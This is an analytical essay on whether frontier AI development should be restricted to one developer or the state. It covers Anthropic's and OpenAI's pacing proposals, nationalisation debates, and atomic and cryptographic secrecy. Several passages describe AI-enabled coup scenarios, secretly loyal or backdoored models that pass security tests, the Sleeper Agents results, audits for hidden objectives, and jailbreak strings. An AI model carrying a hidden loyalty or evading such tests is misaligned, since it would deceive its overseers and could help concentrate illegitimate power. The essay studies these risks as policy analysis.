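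Amodei answers with what he calls a "Race to the Top", described most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In this race, a careful company publishes its safety methods, wins recruits and customers because of them, and so pushes its rivals to copy them. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. This is the right kind of argument because it claims that Anthropic reduces other developers' risk as well as its own. There is at least one good example, from September 2026, when Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise within a day.

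But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, though he adds in a footnote that a company can still have some influence from behind. He admits too that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and thinks that even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate". Nobody outside the industry has measured whether the improvement in safety outweighs the extra speed, and the founders of a leading company are poorly placed to judge.

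When everyone reasons like this, the remedy is a common speed limit rather than exclusive development. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a game-theory preprint in which, under some conditions, both players would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will exploit it. If the developers are sincere, they are in roughly that position, and a limit like the one in Gan's model would let each do what it says it wants. Their support for such a limit doesn't prove sincerity, since members of a cartel would also support it, but what they give up by supporting it is better evidence of their motives.

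### Rules that bind the speaker

A warning is easier to believe from someone who asks for a rule that would hurt them. The rule should apply to the speaker's company at least as strictly as to its competitors, and someone else should enforce it, because a company can drop a rule it enforces on itself when following it becomes expensive.

Anthropic did roughly that in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments first published in 2023, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

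This company policy follows George's reasoning that stopping achieves nothing if others will do the dangerous work anyway. That may be correct for one company, but if every developer adopted the same condition, nobody would pause in a close race, because nobody would have a significant lead. Yet in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race is when a leader is tempted to skimp on safety. The change also shows that a voluntary promise gives premise 3 little support, because the company that made the promise decided on its own when to withdraw it.

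Anthropic did announce the change openly, and it doesn't always give up a principle when keeping it would cost money. That same week, it refused the Pentagon's demand to remove its last two limits on Claude and lost its government business as a result.

### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei moved back towards restraint. The attack on Hugging Face and AI's acceleration of its own development had convinced him that developers must slow down. He proposed three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, limits on the pace of AI agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed at once to the evaluators, whatever its competitors did.

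Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could simply slow down. "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He also told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel". But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that an agreement between competitors to slow down could count as an illegal restriction of output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

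Sacks's challenge is a good test of what a company can do alone. It is less convincing about the rest, since a company that slows down by itself may just fall behind one that doesn't. Sacks makes the same argument about China when he opposes a national pause.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei is sincere, and his objection does not depend on Amodei being dishonest.

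The evaluators have been a mixed success. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites anonymous sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. Its first embedded evaluator, a firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, was new. The American Conservative puts Accenture's fee at $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a strong financial reason not to annoy its client.

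### A power to block models

Amodei went further in Part 2, published on 30 November. In June he had called for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Now he wanted the law to cover training and internal use as well as public release. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. It could block a company from training or deploying a model that crossed a threshold without those safeguards, even if the model posed no immediate threat. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

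This would bind Anthropic in a way its own policy never did. It also answers some of the suspicion about motives. Townhall had complained that the September essay ignored product liability, which would cost Anthropic money, and Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process to replace that liability. Amodei now says complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and states should be free to pass stricter laws. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either.

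The company in the lead would probably lose the most from the waiting period. Hot Air quotes an anonymous critic who thinks Anthropic wants competitors to wait while it catches up. That would make sense if Anthropic were behind, but Karpf says it was leading, and Sacks called it half of a duopoly. Sacks can still object that the rules would hold newcomers back more than either leader. A higher compute threshold would answer much of that objection, so Anthropic could make its case more credible, without giving up much, by supporting one.

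Anthropic has voluntarily adopted milder versions of parts of the plan. It will try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Critics said the company had missed a deadline and presented the delay as a sacrifice, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are right. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports the opposite complaint from Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

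Amodei rejects a ban because he believes developers can build AI safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he writes. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover it was wrong, and the company has acknowledged that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. The promise to stop has the same weakness as the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, because the company alone would decide when it applied.

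Amodei seems to accept the general point. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which is nearly the opposite of what Huang attributed to him. His proposal would let any company that met the conditions build frontier models, so it is a form of licensing rather than exclusive development. It would also move much of the power from the companies to an agency of a government that had tried in February to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

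## The risk of concentrated power

An agency that can block dangerous models can also block models that the politicians who oversee it dislike. A government that controlled the only frontier developer would have much more power, because it would decide what the country's most capable AI does. Premise 4 is that exclusive development does less harm than it prevents. The harm critics fear most is that whoever controls the only developer could use its models to escape the other checks on their power.

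### How control of AI could become control of a country

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. The commander didn't do it. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and the following April the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office.

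Leaders who want to seize power usually need help from many people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need, so that a very small group or even one person could take over an established democracy. The simplest way would be to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.

Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, any of whom could wreck it, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. The unilateralist's curse follows the same formula, but here the public benefits, because one person acting alone can stop something harmful. If the leader replaces 16 of the officers with AI that always obeys, the chance falls to 34 per cent, and if he replaces all 20 it falls to zero. Real refusals are not independent,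 since soldiers often do what they expect others to do, but the example shows that the danger grows well before a government automates everything.

This step is still a forecast, because although armies use AI for office work, intelligence and hacking, no government has disclosed giving it the jobs in which a refusal would stop a coup. Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders, and Davidson and colleagues want rules against using AI for coups. The 2026 litigation over Claude makes that training look less promising, because the appeals court in Washington accepted that a model which might refuse during an operation could be a supply chain risk. The Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, but in an emergency the leader's own lawyers would probably decide what is lawful.

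A developer's leaders could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them. Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots that pass security tests and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. The generals could all be loyal to the constitution and not know that the robots had been trained to serve someone else.

Researchers have demonstrated a small part of this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date is much easier than working patiently for one person's interests, and nobody has publicly identified a secret loyalty of that kind in a commercial model. The nearest example came in July 2025, when users noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company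 xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI treated this as a fault and changed the model's instructions. Users noticed because Grok displayed its searches, which anyone deliberately building in a secret loyalty would hide.

The other danger is that a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design. They could gradually gain power until a coup became easy, and extend their lead by using the AI to build better AI.

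Exclusive access has already happened on a small scale. In the spring of 2026, about 50 organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos while everyone else had to wait. Nobody gained anything close to control of a country from this. By July, OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face, so Anthropic's lead in hacking probably didn't last long, but a law restricting rival developers would have preserved it.

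None of these steps requires exclusive development. A single project would have fewer executives who might plant a secret loyalty in its AI than five companies would, which would make them easier to watch, but there would also be fewer people able to watch them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single developer's secret loyalty affects all of them. No government could follow that advice if the law allowed only one developer. Hadshar and Davidson also tentatively opposed centralising Western AI, in large part because they feared a coup.

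### Public ownership

Some people who worry about concentrated power think it is already in the wrong hands and that the state should take it back. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers the American security state, made an angry version of this case in the autumn of 2026. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs" (Ackerman, 2026). When some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing (Ackerman, 2026). He regards the matter as a "sovereignty question" and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

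Ackerman's best point is that the public can't see inside the laboratories, so it can't tell whether their warnings are true or a way to raise money. Public ownership might help if the new owner published more, but a laboratory run by the security services could easily be more secretive than Anthropic is now.

His chosen law is also a poor fit. The Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expired in 1953, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. More importantly, the act gives its powers to the president. Hegseth had threatened in February to use it against Anthropic. Ackerman fears a dangerous industry "embedding itself within the Security State", but this law would put the industry under the control of the officials who run that state.

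In May, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, made a calmer case. In DBS's *Kopi Time E178*, a podcast about their article, they asked whether the state should nationalise AI or at least hold a substantial part of its equity. The fullest account of their reasoning is by a critic, the Straits Times columnist Vikram Khanna. As Khanna (2026) explains in *Who should own AI?*, they compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can power or destroy a city. They also worry that a handful of firms will turn economic power into political power. They think the public should receive a share of the profits because it paid for much of the underlying research and produced much of the training data.

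In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), technology policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try them. If the government owned AI, he argues, officials would choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He sees dangers to innovation, free speech and political freedom, and prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

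Thierer's argument about discovery works well when people can survive the mistakes. Manufacturers learn from a bad phone because customers stop buying it. But if premise 1 is right and a mistake with frontier AI could be catastrophic, there may be nobody left to learn from it. His point about speech doesn't have this weakness. People increasingly ask AI models about politics, and a government that owned the only good models could influence their answers without passing any law about speech.

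Khanna accepts more of the case for nationalisation. He divides AI into frontier models, the chips and data centres that support them, and the many companies that build applications. He thinks Baig and Annett are most persuasive about frontier models, where the nuclear comparison "holds some water", and least persuasive about applications, where competition matters most. Khanna says they proposed nationalising only parts of the industry, so this disagreement is smaller than it looks. Even for frontier models, he expects state ownership to produce slower and less capable AI, though someone who accepts premise 1 might consider slower progress an advantage. He would rather have the state act as a referee.

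Ackerman, Baig and Annett fear the concentration of power in a few rich owners whom nobody elected, while Thierer fears its concentration in officials who already control the police and the army. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives both sides some support, since it considers plots by heads of state and by the leaders of AI projects. Voters can't remove a company's executives, although companies lack the government's power to jail critics. Nationalising an AI project makes its leaders answerable to elected officials, which helps as long as voters can still remove those officials.

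A government could also own several AI developers and let them operate separately. When France nationalised several dozen banks in 1982, it left many of them running as separate businesses. But AI companies owned by the same government would be a weak check on it.

### Smaller public stakes

By the summer of 2026, the state looked more likely to merge partially with the AI companies than to seize them. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with subsidies, shareholdings and vetoes on national-security grounds, and that on this definition it has already started. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and India may take one in the AI company Sarvam.

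Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. Daily Maverick's *Crossed wires the surprising new socialist inclinations of big tech* (2026) describes his plan, under which a public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and board seats, and pay dividends to citizens. The article also reports a discussion among investors who ruled out half but were open to 5 to 10 per cent as a condition of doing business in America. Altman has suggested giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*.

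Kalash suggests that small, non-voting stakes could make the companies more legitimate, because citizens would share the profits without officials running the business. That would avoid Thierer's worry about officials choosing technical approaches, but a government that owns part of OpenAI makes money when OpenAI beats its rivals, and it also decides what those rivals may build. A fund that held the same percentage of every frontier company would reduce the temptation to favor one of them, though it would still give the government a reason to protect them from new competitors.

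Blueprint for Free Speech reports that Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would rather influence AI companies through regulation, as governments do with airlines and drug companies. But Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* supports public ownership if investors abandon the companies, with pay closer to civil-service levels and no golden parachutes for executives. The proposal concerns who should rescue a failing laboratory, and other private laboratories would keep operating under it.

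### Altman and Brockman on competition

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a joint statement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" and rejects a race that leaves one company as the sole winner. It also proposes two principles for common standards on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

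- Developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.
- A developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

Altman and Brockman want to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

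perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better, so a capability limit would stop developers from going below a certain score without further safeguards.

Perplexity is easy to measure and tracks progress well in the first stage of training. It is less useful for later training, which can make a model much better at hacking but slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would use other tests alongside it. According to Portfolio, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business and published its scores on the same day as OpenAI, also says perplexity is not enough by itself.

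Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model does, which is sensible given what happened at Hugging Face. However, Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

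OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in both competition and common limits. Competition appeals to a company that may not be in the lead, and common limits would stop a rival from pulling further ahead. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* recounts how OpenAI also gained from competition when it replaced Anthropic on classified networks. The article suggests that Altman's public statements of principle are partly meant to make the company look generous before it sells shares to the public. However, OpenAI says that its pause in September hurt its competitive position, and it published perplexity scores that it considers commercially sensitive.

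Altman's emphasis had also changed since the spring. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasted a future in which a few hold power with one in which people share it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out that his alternative focused on giving everyone access to AI, rather than on having a variety of competing providers. But access is a weak protection against concentrated power, because a single company could serve the whole world and still change the model, or cut someone off, whenever it liked.

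Altman and Brockman are right that competition limits the power of any one company, but it can also make it harder for a company to limit the government's power. When Anthropic refused to remove its last two limits, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, which, according to TechRadar, many people thought would be more flexible despite Altman's assurances. If every supplier competes for the same government contracts, the government can keep asking until one agrees. A sole supplier that refused would be much harder to get around, but it would also have a veto over elected officials, which is what Hegseth objected to. A state-owned developer would be unlikely to refuse at all. Competition therefore has to work alongside laws that limit what the government may do with AI, whoever supplies it.

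### Safeguards for a single project

Supporters of a centralised project can reply that democracies already give dangerous powers to armies and intelligence agencies, subject to safeguards. Five safeguards are often discussed, and they would have to work on a project that kept much secret.

Legislatures could interrupt the replacement of people with obedient AI. They can forbid AI from commanding troops or police at home, require the project to train its models to refuse unlawful orders, and cut off its funding. Oversight works much less well in secret, because legislators who know about an abuse but can't tell their colleagues or voters have little power to stop it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden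 knew the answer was false, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying so. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked the details.

Separating training from sale, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest, would reduce exclusive access because several companies would adapt and sell the project's models. But it could make hidden loyalties worse, since every company would start from the same model and *Sleeper Agents* suggests that further training might not remove a loyalty the project had planted. The arrangement could still work if the project kept its training methods secret, but not if it could keep models secret, because it could then hold back its best one and release something weaker.

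Outside audits are the main defence against hidden loyalties. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Auditors with security clearances could have full access to a secret project, so audits could still provide some protection there. But the auditors need to know that the model they examined is the one the government is running, and the leader they are meant to check must not be able to dismiss them. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

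The most direct way to end exclusive access would be to give rival branches of government the same models. A legislature's investigators could use them to search thousands of contracts for signs of a plot, and courts could use them to test the government's technical claims. Neither would have to publish anything, so secrecy is less of an obstacle than it is for public oversight. Both would still need proof that they had the same version as the president, and they would need to run it on their own machines so that the project could not read their questions. Even then, a model with a hidden loyalty could mislead all the branches at once, so this safeguard depends on good audits.

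Expiry dates are meant to stop temporary control from becoming permanent. If the law creating the project lapsed after three years, the project's supporters would have to win another vote to renew it. Secrecy about the project would not remove an expiry date from a public law, but it may leave legislators poorly informed when they debate renewal. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the collection of foreigners' communications without individual warrants, has an expiry date, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024 while much of the evidence about its use was classified. An expiry date also would not prevent a coup before that date. Even if the law lapsed, the project would still have its models, chips and staff, while its former competitors might need years to rebuild.

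Giving rival branches access, supported by thorough audits, looks like the best combination, because both measures can work on classified material and neither depends on a whistleblower. But they would need to be in place before the project had a large lead, since a leader who already had a decisive advantage could refuse to share it.

### What else exclusive development would cost

Premise 4 also has to account for harms that would arise even if nobody attempted a coup, such as the loss of safety research. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used open-weight models to find strings of apparent nonsense that made a model ignore its safety training. Many of the strings also worked on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies learned about this weakness from researchers working without their permission. Criminals could read the paper too,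 so a supporter of exclusive development might prefer to let approved researchers do this work in private. That would keep some of the benefit, but the developer would choose who could look for its mistakes.

Independent criticism also corrects decisions that aren't strictly about safety. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes how Anthropic changed a model's behaviour without telling users, then reversed course after researchers objected. Konwinski accepts that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but he objects to their assumption that the decision was theirs to make, writing that "good intentions are not a governance system". Anthropic's critics could take their work to another company's model, but if there were only one developer, they would risk losing access to all frontier models.

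Ordinary users would be in the same position. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, its customers could at least try a competitor. A monopoly could also charge more and improve its products more slowly. These harms are small compared with a catastrophe, but they are nearly certain.

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to object even to a sole developer that behaves perfectly. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, a developer that could disrupt anyone's bank, hospital or newspaper would make people less free before it had harmed anyone. But Pettit thinks a state can avoid dominating its citizens if they can contest what it does and force it to take account of their interests, which makes the safeguards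 more important.

An example with invented numbers shows how much premise 4 depends on those safeguards. Suppose exclusive development would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, but raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, the total risk falls from 11 per cent to 10 per cent, and premise 4 is true (ignoring the smaller drawbacks). If the safeguards work badly and the chance of dictatorship is 6 per cent instead of 4, the total rises to 12 per cent, and the premise is false. Someone who thinks a dictatorship is only half as bad as the catastrophe would favour exclusive development in both cases.

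Dictatorships often end when soldiers and officials stop obeying, but a dictator with sufficiently capable AI might no longer need them. People might well consider dictatorship a lesser risk than human extinction because extinction is permanent and most dictatorships eventually end, but a dictatorship that relied on such AI might not.

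## Whether research can be kept in few hands: atomic energy, cryptography and AI

Premise 5 is that the restriction can keep others out. If it can't, exclusive development won't do the good its supporters expect or the harm its critics fear. American officials have tried something similar twice, with atomic energy after the Second World War and with cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers, from the 1970s. They slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though the difficulty of making plutonium also contributed a lot. In cryptography they delayed some products but had little effect on research.

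### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is probably the closest American law has come to reserving a technology's development for the government. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and of the plants that made it in quantity. It also barred private companies from owning power reactors or holding patents on atomic weapons.

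The Act also created a category of secrets called Restricted Data. According to Physics World, it covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissile material or using it for power. Information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed until the Commission released it. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Restricted Data* (2021), his history of American nuclear secrecy, that the law left room to treat information about nuclear weapons as "born secret" whoever came up with it. A chemist with no government job who found a better way to purify plutonium might in theory have broken the law by publishing the method.

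By then the Soviet Union already had the most valuable secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, separately passed on some of the same information. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely followed the American design. The CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

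Some politicians found this hard to accept. *To the Grave*, in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, describes a top-secret meeting at which members of Congress debated whether to trust the physicists who agreed that the test had happened. They adjourned without deciding to tighten security.

Historians commonly estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. The Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, which took most of the four years between the first American test and its own. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb, and Britain tested its own in 1952. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but secrecy is only part of the reason. Many others could build them and choose not to, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

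An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California suggests that secrecy does rather little to stop others from designing a nuclear weapon. In 1964 the laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates and no access to weapons secrets to design a bomb from public sources. They finished in under three years, and the laboratory judged their design credible. To build the bomb, they would still have needed plutonium.

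### Licensed reactors and the *Progressive* case

The state's monopoly on reactors lasted eight years. Congress wanted civilian nuclear power, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms own and run reactors under licence and gave vetted companies access to some Restricted Data. The government kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons, and it owned the reactor fuel until 1964.

This compromise was possible because a power reactor and a bomb need different materials. Most commercial reactors run on uranium that is far too dilute for a weapon, so a regulator can allow one grade and guard the other. There is no similar physical difference between a model that finds software flaws to repair them and one that finds them to attack.

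In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb uses radiation from a small atomic bomb to compress and ignite a second stage. Morland had no security clearance and had worked this out from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data, and in March a federal judge stopped the magazine from publishing it.

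In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeals court decided whether the state may suppress an idea that a citizen has worked out for himself. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the possibility that officials leaked the secret themselves by trying to suppress Morland's drawings, since anyone following a lawsuit can learn from it which drawings are worth studying.

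The case exposed the weakness of trying to keep principles secret. But nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, which also requires fissile material and a great deal of engineering.

### GCHQ's secret and its rediscovery

Cryptography research does not depend on a scarce material such as plutonium. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that in principle they didn't need to share a key beforehand. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one in 1974. GCHQ kept all three discoveries secret until 1997.

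Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the general idea in 1976, together with a method equivalent to Williamson's. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented RSA, a slightly more general version of what Cocks had found. None of them knew about GCHQ's work. The whole method takes a few lines:

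1. Choose two prime numbers, p and q, and multiply them to get n.
2. Choose numbers e and d so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1) × (q − 1).
3. Publish n and e, and keep d secret.
4. To encrypt a number m, anyone can calculate m^e, divide by n and send the remainder, c.
5. To decrypt it, the owner calculates c^d and divides by n. The remainder is m.

With p = 3 and q = 11, n is 33 and (p − 1) × (q − 1) is 20. If e is 3, d can be 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. To send the number 4, someone calculates 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The owner calculates 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who could split n into p and q could work out d. Splitting 33 is easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer split n in a reasonable time when it has many hundreds of digits.

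GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but outside researchers discovered it independently after about six. Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the American atomic bomb, but the Soviets still needed years to produce the fissile material. A government can therefore guard a secret well and still lose its monopoly if other capable people are working on the same problem with equipment they already own.

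### The NSA and the academics

The NSA did not welcome this competition. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting could break arms-export law. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and the agency denied having prompted him. Stanford's lawyers took the warning seriously, so Hellman presented his students' work in their place at a conference that autumn.

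The pressure became official in April 1978, when the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep secret a cipher device he had tried to patent. He risked prison if he disobeyed. Davida and his university complained publicly, and the government withdrew the order about two months later.

The NSA then sought researchers' cooperation. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication and consider its objections. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented. Many researchers sent papers, and the agency objected to few of them. The scheme probably worked because it required so little of researchers. The NSA couldn't compel anyone who refused, and it had no control over foreigners.

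In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It followed a National Academy of Sciences study, which found that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. The directive says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must use classification, and must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards the grant.

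The directive forces officials to identify a secret in advance, instead of letting them intimidate a professor after she has found something. Physics Today welcomed it as a milestone in its editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole. The directive's last sentence does leave a large one, because it allows other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control laws.

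The directive also covers only fundamental research, which it distinguishes from proprietary research. This limit matters more for AI than it did in 1985, because companies now do most frontier AI research and keep much of it private. NSDD-189 would make it harder for the government to silence a university group studying training methods on a federal grant, but it gives almost no protection to the same work at OpenAI.

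### Bernstein and the end of the export rules

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he had written, but export law restricted its publication. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that computer source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel agreed by two to one in 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the case ended without a binding appellate decision. Officials had also backed down in the case of *The Progressive* before a higher court could rule.

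By then the rules were hard to defend. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and foreign firms were willing to sell it. The rules also treated a disk differently from a book with the same program printed in it. Supporters of the encryption program PGP took advantage of this by publishing its source code on paper. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Supporters of government secrecy have a better example in the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, the cipher that the United States adopted for unclassified use in 1977. Academics suspected that the NSA had weakened it, because the agency had been involved in IBM's design and would not explain some of the design choices. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that compares how small changes to a message alter the encrypted result. DES resisted it surprisingly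 well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that IBM had known about the attack in 1974, that the NSA already knew about it, and that they had designed DES to withstand the attack and then kept it secret.

The NSA and IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years, and the public got a stronger cipher, DES, out of it. This is good evidence that research can sometimes stay in few hands. But the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, and IBM settled on 56 bits instead of 64, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try. In 1998 a campaign group broke DES in under three days by trying keys on a machine that cost less than $250,000. The secrecy also hurt outsiders. The Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and differential cryptanalysis broke it. When the US government replaced DES, it ran an open international competition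 and chose a Belgian design.

### Chips and uranium

AI is closer to the atomic bomb than to cryptography in its need for scarce equipment. The most advanced chips depend on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. A few governments acting together could control this supply more tightly than anyone ever controlled uranium.

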